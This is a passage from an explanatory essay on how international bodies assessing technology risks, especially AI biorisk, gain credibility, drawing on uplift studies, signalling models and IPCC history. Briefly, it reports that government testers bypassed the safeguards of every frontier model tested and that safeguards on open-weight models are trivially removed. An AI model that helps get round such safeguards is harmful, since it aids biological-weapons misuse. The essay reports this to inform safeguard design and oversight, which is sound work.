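# International bodies that assess the risks of emerging technologies: what makes them credible and how they can be designed

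## What do international bodies that assess technology risks do?

Governments sometimes set up a common body to tell them how dangerous a technology is, or whether a state or company has kept a promise about it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), probably the best known of these bodies, reviews climate research for its member governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI).

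The question of whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus shows how much the jobs differ. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. What it has learned is stored in its model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

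Four kinds of body could take up the question about the virus, and each would need something different to answer it.

| Kind of body | What it works from | What it produces | Power it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment panel | Published research, with expert review | A summary of what is known about the risk, and how firmly | Control over its own text; it inspects no one |
| Testing body | The model itself | Measurements of the model's abilities and safeguards | Access to the model, plus the staff and laboratories to test it |
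| Verification body | An agreed rule, the developer's records, inspections | A finding that a particular state or company kept the rule or broke it | A right to demand records and enter sites |
| Incident investigator | Traces of an event: logs, samples, witnesses | An account of the causes, usually with recommendations | Authority to secure evidence and question people |

### Summarising the research and testing the model

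*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an example of such an assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, and an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations. On biology, it finds that AI models can give detailed laboratory instructions, and that one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is much less clear whether this raises a beginner's real chance of success. Uplift studies test this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect. A later one, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially with stand-in tasks.

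The team used evidence published before December 2025. Two studies that seem to contradict each other came out in February 2026, the same month as the document.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted.

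Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

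So few finished that that comparison could not have detected a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

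A panel has to interpret these two results. They are compatible if it is easier to help someone answer questions about biology than to help them do it, which seems likely. But the reason the people in the laboratory failed matters a great deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models should help more, and a result from mid-2025 will not stay reassuring for long. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience was never much of a defence. An assessment panel can compare these readings and judge how well the evidence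 supports each, but it cannot run the experiment needed to decide between them.

A testing body can produce its own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* collects results from more than 30 frontier systems that the institute, a government organisation, has examined since November 2023. In one study, its researchers asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those using the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of the AI group did. The figure is therefore not comparable with the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured, or with the 1.4 from the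 laboratory.

The institute also tries to bypass the safeguards that are supposed to stop a model from answering dangerous requests. It has succeeded with every system it has tested, but the effort required varies. For two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to extract answers on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A review of published papers would not have contained this information, because nobody had it until the institute ran its tests.

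Testing also has limits. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker would have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, weaponise it and release it. Testing that whole path is very hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be of no practical use to a beginner. Righetti proposed a randomised trial whose result would persuade policymakers, and he later became a senior author of the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues. Even a good trial covers only the models it tests. The UK institute does not claim that its evaluations can certify a system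 as safe.

### Checking a promise and reconstructing a failure

A verification body starts from a rule. For the virus question, the rule might require a developer to add specified safeguards before release if it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The closest existing rules are mostly policies that companies have written for themselves. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the company's own danger threshold. OpenAI took similar precautions with two of its systems. Bengio and colleagues report that both companies acted without definitive evidence of danger.

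A body that verifies a developer's safety commitments would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, reported the results accurately, and put its safeguards into operation. It would need internal records and probably the right to inspect sites, much as the IAEA has with nuclear plants. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe this function as audits and evaluations, followed by certificates or licences, and expect it to be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides. Verifying compliance also doesn't establish whether a model is safe, because a company may follow a weak rule exactly and still release a dangerous model, or break a reporting rule over a harmless one.

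An incident investigator examines an event after it has happened. This practice is most established in aviation, where the Dutch Safety Board, for instance, led the international inquiry into the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. If police found an amateur with a laptop and a culture of a dangerous pathogen, an investigator would want to know which AI model the person had used, what it had answered, whether a safeguard had failed, and whether a search engine would have given the same help. Most of this information would be in the conversation logs.

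When a company hosts an AI model, the logs belong to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The users had hidden their countries, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. Outsiders therefore know only what Anthropic chose to publish about the five cases. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, so there may be no company log. RAND's researchers found that removing the safeguards from such models was trivial and cheap.

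### Why governments hand the task to someone else

Governments have reason to do this work jointly, though each could in principle do it alone, partly because the danger crosses borders. An AI model built in one country can help a user in a second make a virus that would infect people in a third. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may be ineffective even at protecting a country's own territory. Scholefield and colleagues add that competition between countries can lead each to neglect safety if none can see what the others are doing.

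That explains why governments might want a common answer, and they delegate the work of finding it because few of them can do the science. The laboratory trial needed 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety facility, blinded assessors and a statistical plan fixed in advance to answer one question about one generation of models. The UK institute compares models with people who hold doctorates, employs experts to break safeguards, and has checked selected AI-written protocols in the laboratory. Most ministries have nothing like this. The field is also small. SecureBio staff worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, the transcript analysis of the rival trial, and the essay that plays down inexperience as a barrier. This overlap does not make any of the work wrong, but a government without its own experts would struggle to notice it, let alone judge whether it matters.

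The people who know most about an AI model also have a stake in how its risks are assessed. A developer decides which tests to run before release and how much of the results to publish, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. People may suspect a company of playing down a danger, but War on the Rocks reports that some also dismiss insiders' warnings that their technology threatens human lives as a marketing stunt. An honest developer therefore has trouble being believed, whether it is reassuring the public or warning it. The literature on institutions has a similar problem, since several contributors to the paper by Ho and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they wrote it.

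A government agency does not have the company's commercial motive, but it has a national one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the institute's findings as the product of two years of government-led testing. That counts in their favour in London, but a government that regards Britain as an adversary's ally may see it as a reason for doubt. Such a government cannot check the findings by repeating the tests, because the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The problem is worse between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Beijing would have grounds to suspect a trade measure if American officials announced that a Chinese model was unsafe, and little reason to believe them if they announced that an American model was safe.

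A common body is meant to give both sides a finding that neither wrote alone, but it is still subject to politics. Ho and colleagues expect that even a purely scientific commission on AI would have to resist the politicisation of its work and would have little research to summarise.

### What counts as confidential model information

Much of what an assessor would like to see is secret. Confidential model information covers anything about a model that its developer, or a government, has reason to keep from outsiders:

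- model weights, since a copy of them is a copy of the product, and a thief can strip out the safeguards
- training data and methods, which competitors could use to build an equivalent model
- unreleased test results, which may reveal a weakness or a dangerous ability, or simply how good the next product is
- security arrangements, because a description of the locks is useful to a burglar
- dangerous outputs, such as working instructions for making a pathogen, which would do harm if they appeared as evidence in a public document

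A developer that publishes a model's weights may still keep the training data and test results private.

An outside assessor who is refused information usually cannot tell whether the refusal protects the public, a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Companies keep their training methods secret for their own benefit, but they may withhold a recipe for a toxin to keep people safe. Bengio and colleagues found that developers and researchers report chemical and biological evaluations in varying detail or withhold the results entirely because they are sensitive. Governments often classify the relevant data, and a scientist who runs or publishes a realistic weapons study risks breaching national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often measure how much a model helps with harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

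The problem of access is how to get past that refusal without releasing the secret. Even if one assessor gained access, the problem of trust between rivals would remain. The more a body is allowed to see, the more each government will worry about whom its experts answer to, and a government that has not seen the secret information has to decide whether to believe those who have.

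## What makes a finding believable to governments that disagree?

A government that cannot check a finding for itself has to judge it by outward signs. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes people considering whether the process seemed to let interests decide the result, whether experts they respect took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. Rival governments respect different experts and remember different mistakes, so they can look at the same signs and still disagree.

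Cash and colleagues argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (*PNAS*, 2003) that an assessment is more likely to influence decisions when all its audiences find it credible, relevant and legitimate. They wanted to explain why decision makers so often ignore competent research, and their theory became popular among scholars of science advice.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

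Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes that a body's findings are technically sound and honestly reported. Relevance, which the literature usually calls salience, is how well the findings fit the decisions governments face and whether they arrive in time to inform them. Legitimacy is the degree to which an audience accepts that the process was fair and took its interests into account. People judge legitimacy by who took part, who chose them, and whose concerns got onto the agenda.

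These are all judgements that an audience makes, so the same document can be credible to one government and not to another. People are also more willing to trust a source that others already trust.

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment needs a minimum of each quality, and that extra amounts of one cannot make up for a serious lack of another. They give the Global Biodiversity Assessment as an example of one that lacked relevance. Its main audience, the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored its findings. The early IPCC had a problem with legitimacy, because participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

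The working paper draws on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and original case studies in four fields. The most useful cases compare places that handled similar problems differently. Farmers across the US Great Plains have been depleting a huge aquifer they share. In southwest Nebraska, a local water manager and an agricultural adviser brought interested parties together from the 1970s to build models of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if the state capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal scientists did the complex modelling and used peer review, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. Several water districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but lacked the evidence to convince their constituents.

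The comparison of El Niño forecasts is similar. A centre founded in 1994 for the US-affiliated Pacific islands met regularly with water managers, farmers and emergency officials, and used their local data in its forecasts. In southern Africa, an institute at Columbia University in New York tried to do some of the same work but struggled as a foreign organisation. Farmers there often received forecasts too late or did not know how to interpret them.

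The case closest to a dispute between rivals concerns cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Official estimates of the stock used catch rates from the offshore fleet but had no way to include reports from inshore fishermen, who were seeing their catches fall. The inshore fishermen attacked the estimates as unfair, and the stock then collapsed. The unfair process was probably also less accurate, because it excluded people who had noticed the decline. Canada's fisheries department later opened its assessments to more participants, and preliminary interviews suggested that legitimacy and credibility improved.

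### The price of including governments

Including more people can make a panel more legitimate but less credible. Suppose a panel of independent scientists lets each member government nominate an expert. The panel gains legitimacy because governments that previously had no say now have a nominee on it. But readers may wonder whether a nominee speaks as a scientist or for a ministry, so the panel may lose credibility even if every nominee is excellent. The loss will vary between governments, since each is likely to be reassured by its own nominee and worried by its rival's.

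Keeping officials out also has a drawback. Plant breeders at international research centres once excluded farmers from their work because they feared that involving them would make trials less standardised. The research stayed credible to other scientists, but the crops did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities the farmers wanted, such as good taste and keeping well in storage.

One way round this is to involve different groups at different stages. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups that helped set its agenda, then handed the analysis to a narrower group of experts. The Nebraska modellers likewise let users choose the questions while scientists controlled the methods. The IPCC runs the risk at the end of the process instead, by having governments approve its summaries. Cash and colleagues found no formula for the right balance.

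*Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2014) identifies four trade-offs in bodies that advise on biodiversity. The trade-off between speed and quality is especially difficult in assessing AI. The International AI Safety Report would have had a better chapter on biology if it had waited for the two conflicting studies of novices, but other new research would have come out by then.

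### How good is the evidence for this account?

Some people who study the users of advice have disputed this framework. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers about urban water. They concluded that the three criteria mostly reflect how scientists see the problem, and proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Tangney, in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that people often use the original framework ambiguously. That seems right, and some of the disagreement may be about labels, since timing and applicability are close to what Cash and colleagues mean by relevance. More importantly, legitimacy has no obvious counterpart on the new list. Officials managing a city's water may take a fair process for granted in a way that rival states can't.

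*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* gives the framework some support. It examines how the World Health Organization made policy on two kinds of preventive malaria treatment. Technically good evidence did not bring universal agreement, even in this highly technocratic setting. The evidence also had to fit the policy question, and the experts worried about whether the process was legitimate. But the experts were technical advisers, so the result is also compatible with Dunn and Laing's complaint that the framework's criteria describe what scientists care about.

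A larger weakness is that most of the support comes from case studies. *Volcano alert level systems* puts the number behind the *PNAS* article at more than 30. A researcher who already knows that governments ignored a report can easily find somebody who thought it irrelevant or unfair. A stronger test would rate assessments on all three qualities before anyone knew how governments had responded to them. Later work, such as *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, has often used the criteria as a starting point instead of testing them. In *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, Cash and Belloy (2020) asked whether the model still holds in a "post-truth" world and tentatively concluded that it does.

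The framework is probably best used as a list of ways to fail. It also barely addresses deliberate deception. The Nebraska farmers may have doubted that federal scientists understood their land, but they had no reason to think the scientists worked for an enemy. Economists have studied what a listener should believe when the adviser has something to gain.

### How much can a biased adviser convey?

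*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the listener does not, such as how dangerous a technology is. The adviser sends a message, and the listener chooses a response that affects them both. The listener cannot check the message but knows which way the adviser is biased. Economists call this cheap talk, because the adviser faces no penalty for lying.

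In a simple example of the model, danger runs from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the danger, while the adviser always wants one 10 points stronger. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. If the listener believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The listener would expect that and subtract 10, the adviser would then add 20, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

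A vaguer message can still be believed. The adviser says only whether the danger is below or above 30, and the listener responds at the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both. The adviser prefers 15 when the danger is lower than 30 and 65 when it is higher, and so has no reason to lie about which it is.

The amount of detail depends on how far the two sides' wishes diverge. With a gap of 1 point, the adviser can convey as many as seven grades of danger. With a gap of 10 there are only two, and with a gap of 25 or more the listener learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved much more generally that the adviser will report only a range, and that under some further assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford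 and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

This also hurts the adviser. Before learning how great the danger is, both sides would prefer the most detailed messages that their interests allow. An honest AI developer is in the same position when nobody believes its reassurances.

People seem to behave roughly as these models predict, at least in the laboratory. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had an expert recommend one of two options to a decision maker who could also reject both. Like a salesperson, the expert profited only if the decision maker took one of them. Recommendations could still persuade when the two options were similar enough from the expert's point of view, and listeners discounted a recommendation when they knew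 the expert favoured that option. When listeners are unsure whether an expert is biased, an honest expert may recommend the option that a biased one would not, just to avoid looking biased. An international panel could face the same temptation if it expected a finding to look like a favour to one government.

One remedy is to ask a second adviser. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, it is never better than consulting the less biased one alone. Even experts with opposing biases don't reveal everything they know in a single round, but they may do so in a longer debate where they can rebut each other.

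This is a good argument for putting experts from rival countries on the same panel, but a poor one for collecting statements from several companies that all want their products to look safe. The experts in the model also already know the facts. If neither an American nor a Chinese scientist has seen a test, they cannot correct each other about it, even if they have opposite leanings.

The listener also has to know the direction of each adviser's bias. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) consider experts who alone know their own biases and announce them before the decision maker chooses whom to consult. The decision maker can't verify these announcements, and the experts face no direct penalty for lying. Conflict-of-interest rules face the same problem, since advisers can also misstate their interests if nobody can check their declarations.

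A listener can learn from an adviser's silence when the adviser cannot fake evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which advisers can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, an adviser with good results would show them, so the listener suspects the worst of one who shows nothing. That inference is weaker for AI developers, who may have innocent reasons for secrecy.

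### When a government suspects the body itself

Governments often do not know whether an international body is biased, and they may suspect different biases. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. A verification body examines whether a state has broken an agreement, and everyone initially believes there is a 20% chance that it has. The body detects 80% of violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5% of cases where there was none.

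In 1,000 such cases there would be 200 violations, of which the body would catch 160 and miss 40. It would wrongly accuse 40 of the 800 compliant states and clear the other 760. An accusation would therefore be right in 160 cases out of 200, or 80%. A clean report would be wrong in 40 cases out of 800, so the chance of a violation after a clean report would be 5%, down from 20%.

Now suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has captured the body and controls what it reports. If a captured body always reports "clean", 300 of the 1,000 cases get a clean report whether or not there was a violation. The other 700 produce 112 correct accusations and 28 false ones, so an accusation is still 80% likely to be correct. But 88 of the 860 clean reports now miss a violation, so the chance of a violation after a clean report doubles to about 10%.

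If a captured body always accuses, accusations become less believable. There are now 440 accusations, of which only 172 are correct, so an accusation has about a 39% chance of being right. Only an honest body issues clean reports, so the chance of a violation after a clean report is still 5%.

| What the government suspects | Chance of a violation after a "clean" report | Chance of a violation after an accusation |
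| --- | --- | --- |
| No capture | 5% | 80% |
| 30% chance of a body that always says "clean" | about 10% | 80% |
| 30% chance of a body that always accuses | 5% | about 39% |

Governments fear different kinds of capture, so they doubt different findings. A government that expects its rival to cheat will worry that a captured body would cover up violations, so it will find the body's reassurances less convincing. A government that expects to be a target will worry about being framed, and will discount accusations. Suppose both would support sanctions if they thought a violation more likely than not. After an accusation, the government that fears a cover-up is ready to act and the one that fears a frame-up is not, even though they disagree only about who might have captured the body.

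The accusation also changes what governments think of the body. In the frame-up case, 300 of the 440 accusations come from a captured body, so a government that began with a 30% suspicion of capture should now put it at 68%. A body can lose much of its standing by making a single correct accusation. A government that instead fears a cover-up can rule it out as soon as the body accuses someone, because in this example a body captured to cover things up never accuses anyone. Findings are most persuasive when they go against the bias that a government suspected.

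The size of these effects depends on the numbers assumed. Violations are fairly rare in the example, so a body that accuses everybody makes many false accusations. A more suspicious government might start by putting the chance of a violation at 50%. A clean report from a body it knew to be honest would lower that to 17%. If it saw a 30% chance that the body was covering up violations, the same report would lower it only to 31%, which may be too high for the government to give up a weapon or a technological lead. Real capture is also usually subtler than in the example, and a body that slants only its most important findings would be much harder to recognise than one that always gives the same answer.

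### Disputes that better science cannot settle

Governments may accept an assessment's findings and still disagree about what to do. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. illustrates this in *The Honest Broker* (2007) by comparing people facing a tornado with a public argument about abortion. Those facing the tornado all want to survive, so a reliable forecast largely settles what they should do. More medical information would not end the argument about abortion, because the two sides want different things.

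Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, doubts that facts can always be separated from values. In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, she argues that expert evidence in court exists to support or contest an account of what went wrong, so judgements about facts and values are inseparable within it. A verification body's finding is similar in that it supports or contests a charge against a particular state.

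Both objections give reason to doubt that a good enough panel would produce agreement, but a panel can still narrow the range of facts in dispute. The laboratory trial could not settle whether an AI model helps a beginner make a virus, but the question has an answer, and a larger trial could rule out some of the estimates that are still possible. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for letting anybody download a powerful model, but they could no longer defend their positions with estimates that the trial had excluded.

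Jasanoff's point applies even more strongly to the choice of a standard of proof. The body in the invented example accuses 40 compliant states and misses 40 violators. Its inspectors could miss fewer violators by accusing on weaker evidence, but they would then accuse more compliant states. Scientists can estimate how many more, but they cannot say how many false accusations are acceptable to catch one violator. If the body chooses the standard quietly, it makes a political decision and presents it as a technical one. It could instead publish the error rates for several standards and have the governments choose one before there is a particular state to accuse.

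## How did the climate and ozone panels gain authority, and where did they lose it?

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Governments decide what each report will cover and agree on the wording of its summary, while more than a thousand volunteer scientists write and review the chapters. This division of work led climate negotiators to consider the reports, but it has also caused some of the IPCC's worst problems.

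### How the IPCC produces a report

Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, a scoping meeting of scientists and officials drafts an outline, and the member governments then settle the scope, schedule and budget. They are therefore unlikely to receive a report on questions that don't interest them, as governments did with the Global Biodiversity Assessment. But the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, warned that fixing the outline so early makes it hard to include new science. Governments also ask about little-studied subjects, such as the cost of adapting to a warmer climate.

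Governments and observer organisations next nominate experts. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways of limiting it. Each group's elected leaders choose its authors and may pick people who were not nominated. Each author team should reflect a range of views and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Scientists from those countries told the InterAcademy Council that their governments did not always nominate the best candidates, because officials either did not know who they were or put politics first.

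Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second, for at least another eight. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have dealt with the comments, but the authors decide the final text. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished. The 2007 report received 90,000 comments.

The Summary for Policymakers is the part officials are most likely to read, and governments negotiate it line by line in a session that *Politics of approval* describes as their last opportunity to control what the report will mean. The paper notes that governments often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens. Sessions last several days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours large delegations and delegates who can stay alert without sleep.

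Governments "approve" the summary but only "accept" the chapters. Accepting the chapters means agreeing that they are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating the wording. The authors attend the approval session and can reject a change that contradicts the chapters, but they can't keep a true sentence in the summary if a government refuses to agree to it.

### What "likely" means

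Authors also have to tell governments how sure they are, but people understand words like "likely" very differently. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tied seven such phrases to probabilities.

| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
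| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of the IPCC's probability ranges overlap, so a finding with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". A finding that the IPCC calls "likely" may have a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

Authors rate confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", which does not express probability. They base the rating on the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far the evidence and experts agree (low, medium or high). They should normally give a probability for an outcome only if their confidence is at least high.

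For example, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). If that is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. In the IPCC's vocabulary, that would be "likely" but not "very likely". However, a single trial in which very few people finished hardly justifies high confidence, so an author following the IPCC's guidance would probably write "limited evidence" instead of "likely".

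Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask for a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how its authors reached each judgement. They advise authors to write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

Readers still misunderstand the phrases. The InterAcademy Council cited research in which people underestimated the chance of events described as very probable and overestimated the chance of those described as very improbable. Their estimates were more accurate when the text gave a number as well as a word. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) noted that the IPCC had not updated its framework since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently.

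### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 volume on the effects of climate change stated that glaciers in the Himalayas were receding faster than anywhere else and were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the present rate continued. The source was a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a magazine article. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* gives the correct date as 2350.

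The review process should have caught this. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and did not criticise it. In the second draft, the sentence after the claim predicted that the glaciers would shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, and a reviewer objected, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The chapter's writers recorded that they had missed this comment. Another reviewer, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the western Himalaya, which seemed to be growing, and pointed to research on them. The writers replied that they could not get hold of the references. India's government asked for a supporting reference when it saw the claim in a draft of the summary. The writing team removed the relevant boxes from the summary, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

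The InterAcademy Council could reconstruct all this because the IPCC had kept the comments and replies and made them public. The record was embarrassing, but the Council could see from it that the authors had ignored good criticism, the review editors had let them, and nobody had properly checked a source that had not been peer-reviewed.

The IPCC then handled the error badly. India's environment ministry had questioned in a November 2009 paper whether the glaciers were retreating abnormally, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that a paragraph in the 938-page volume rested on "poorly substantiated estimates". *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* (Raloff) quotes the IPCC as saying that its standards of evidence "were not applied properly". India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said in The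 Independent that the claim was not based on "an iota of scientific evidence".

The glacier error did not affect the IPCC's main conclusions about human influence on the climate, but it confirmed critics' suspicion that the panel exaggerated. An equally large error in the other direction would probably have damaged its credibility less. Polls showed declining confidence in climate science in Britain and the United States. It is hard to say how much the error contributed, because somebody had released climate scientists' private emails from the University of East Anglia shortly before, and critics read those as evidence of manipulation.

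### What the 2010 review changed

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures, but not the climate science. The council's 12-member committee judged the process successful overall. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be wrong, a subtler problem than the glacier date. One such statement was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", which is compatible with almost any outcome.

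Some reforms followed quickly, and the IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures at a meeting in Kampala:

- The working groups had each used the uncertainty scales in their own way, and now had common guidance.
- Authors had to check the quality of every source. The new rules excluded blogs and personal communications, and in general newspapers and magazines.
- An alleged error now went through a fixed procedure. If the original authors denied it and an initial review group disagreed with them, at least three experts who had not worked on the chapter would examine it.
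- The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and set up an executive committee to act between its full meetings, though without the independent outsiders that the reviewers had recommended.

The IPCC did not make its review fully independent. The InterAcademy Council had pointed out that the people responsible for preparing a report also chose its review editors. Under the 2013 procedures, a working group's leaders still chose the editors, and normally one of those leaders would serve as an editor. Governments also kept line-by-line approval, although the Council had suggested that they could adopt the summary section by section, which would be faster and leave less room for political interference.

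### The figures that governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on limiting emissions. The report grouped countries by income and showed how emissions had changed in each group. Emissions had risen steeply in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

Several developing countries objected to the figures that split developing countries by income. Since 1992 the UN climate treaty had required developed countries to lead in cutting emissions and given developing countries much lighter duties. The figures could be used to argue for giving the richer developing countries new obligations. The delegates could not agree, so the figures and the text about them were cut from the summary.

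Some of the report's authors wrote in *Science* that July about the dispute. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of the material and argued for better ways of categorising countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that a choice of categories has political implications, even when every number is right, and that authors should take these into account. They did not see the episode simply as politicians suppressing science.

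That point is fair for the country groups but harder to make for the section on international cooperation. The economist Robert Stavins, one of its lead authors, complained to the IPCC's leaders that governments had cut nearly three-quarters of the section's text, sometimes because only one or two countries objected.

### Is line-by-line approval worth it?

The IPCC (2021) defends approval as a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it, which it says makes statements clearer. Supporters of approval also argue that a government cannot easily disown a text if its delegates agreed to every line. Most respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire thought this "buy-in" important, even though they raised more concerns about approval than about any other part of the process.

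Another advantage is that an oil exporter's agreement to a strong statement about the harm from fossil fuels gives other governments information that a scientist's signature would not. Omissions aren't informative in the same way. Someone who read only the 2014 summary could not tell whether the missing figures were wrong, unimportant or inconvenient.

Governments can also back away from a report without disputing its text. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report and wanted only to "note" it.

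On balance, the bargain seems reasonable for the IPCC, mainly because governments do not edit the chapters line by line. The figures they removed from the summary in Berlin stayed in the full report, where anyone could find them. A panel that published only a negotiated summary would get the same support from governments, but its readers could not find out what it had left out.

### Why the ozone treaty let industry in

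The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has separate panels for science, for environmental effects, and for technology and economics. Governments receive the panels' findings without approving the reports line by line, then argue about what to do at their own meetings.

The scientific panel had a head start because some 150 scientists from several countries had produced a joint assessment of the ozone layer in 1985, which replaced competing national ones. But negotiators also needed to know how quickly factories could stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and academic journals contained little about that. The engineers who knew worked for companies that made or used the chemicals.

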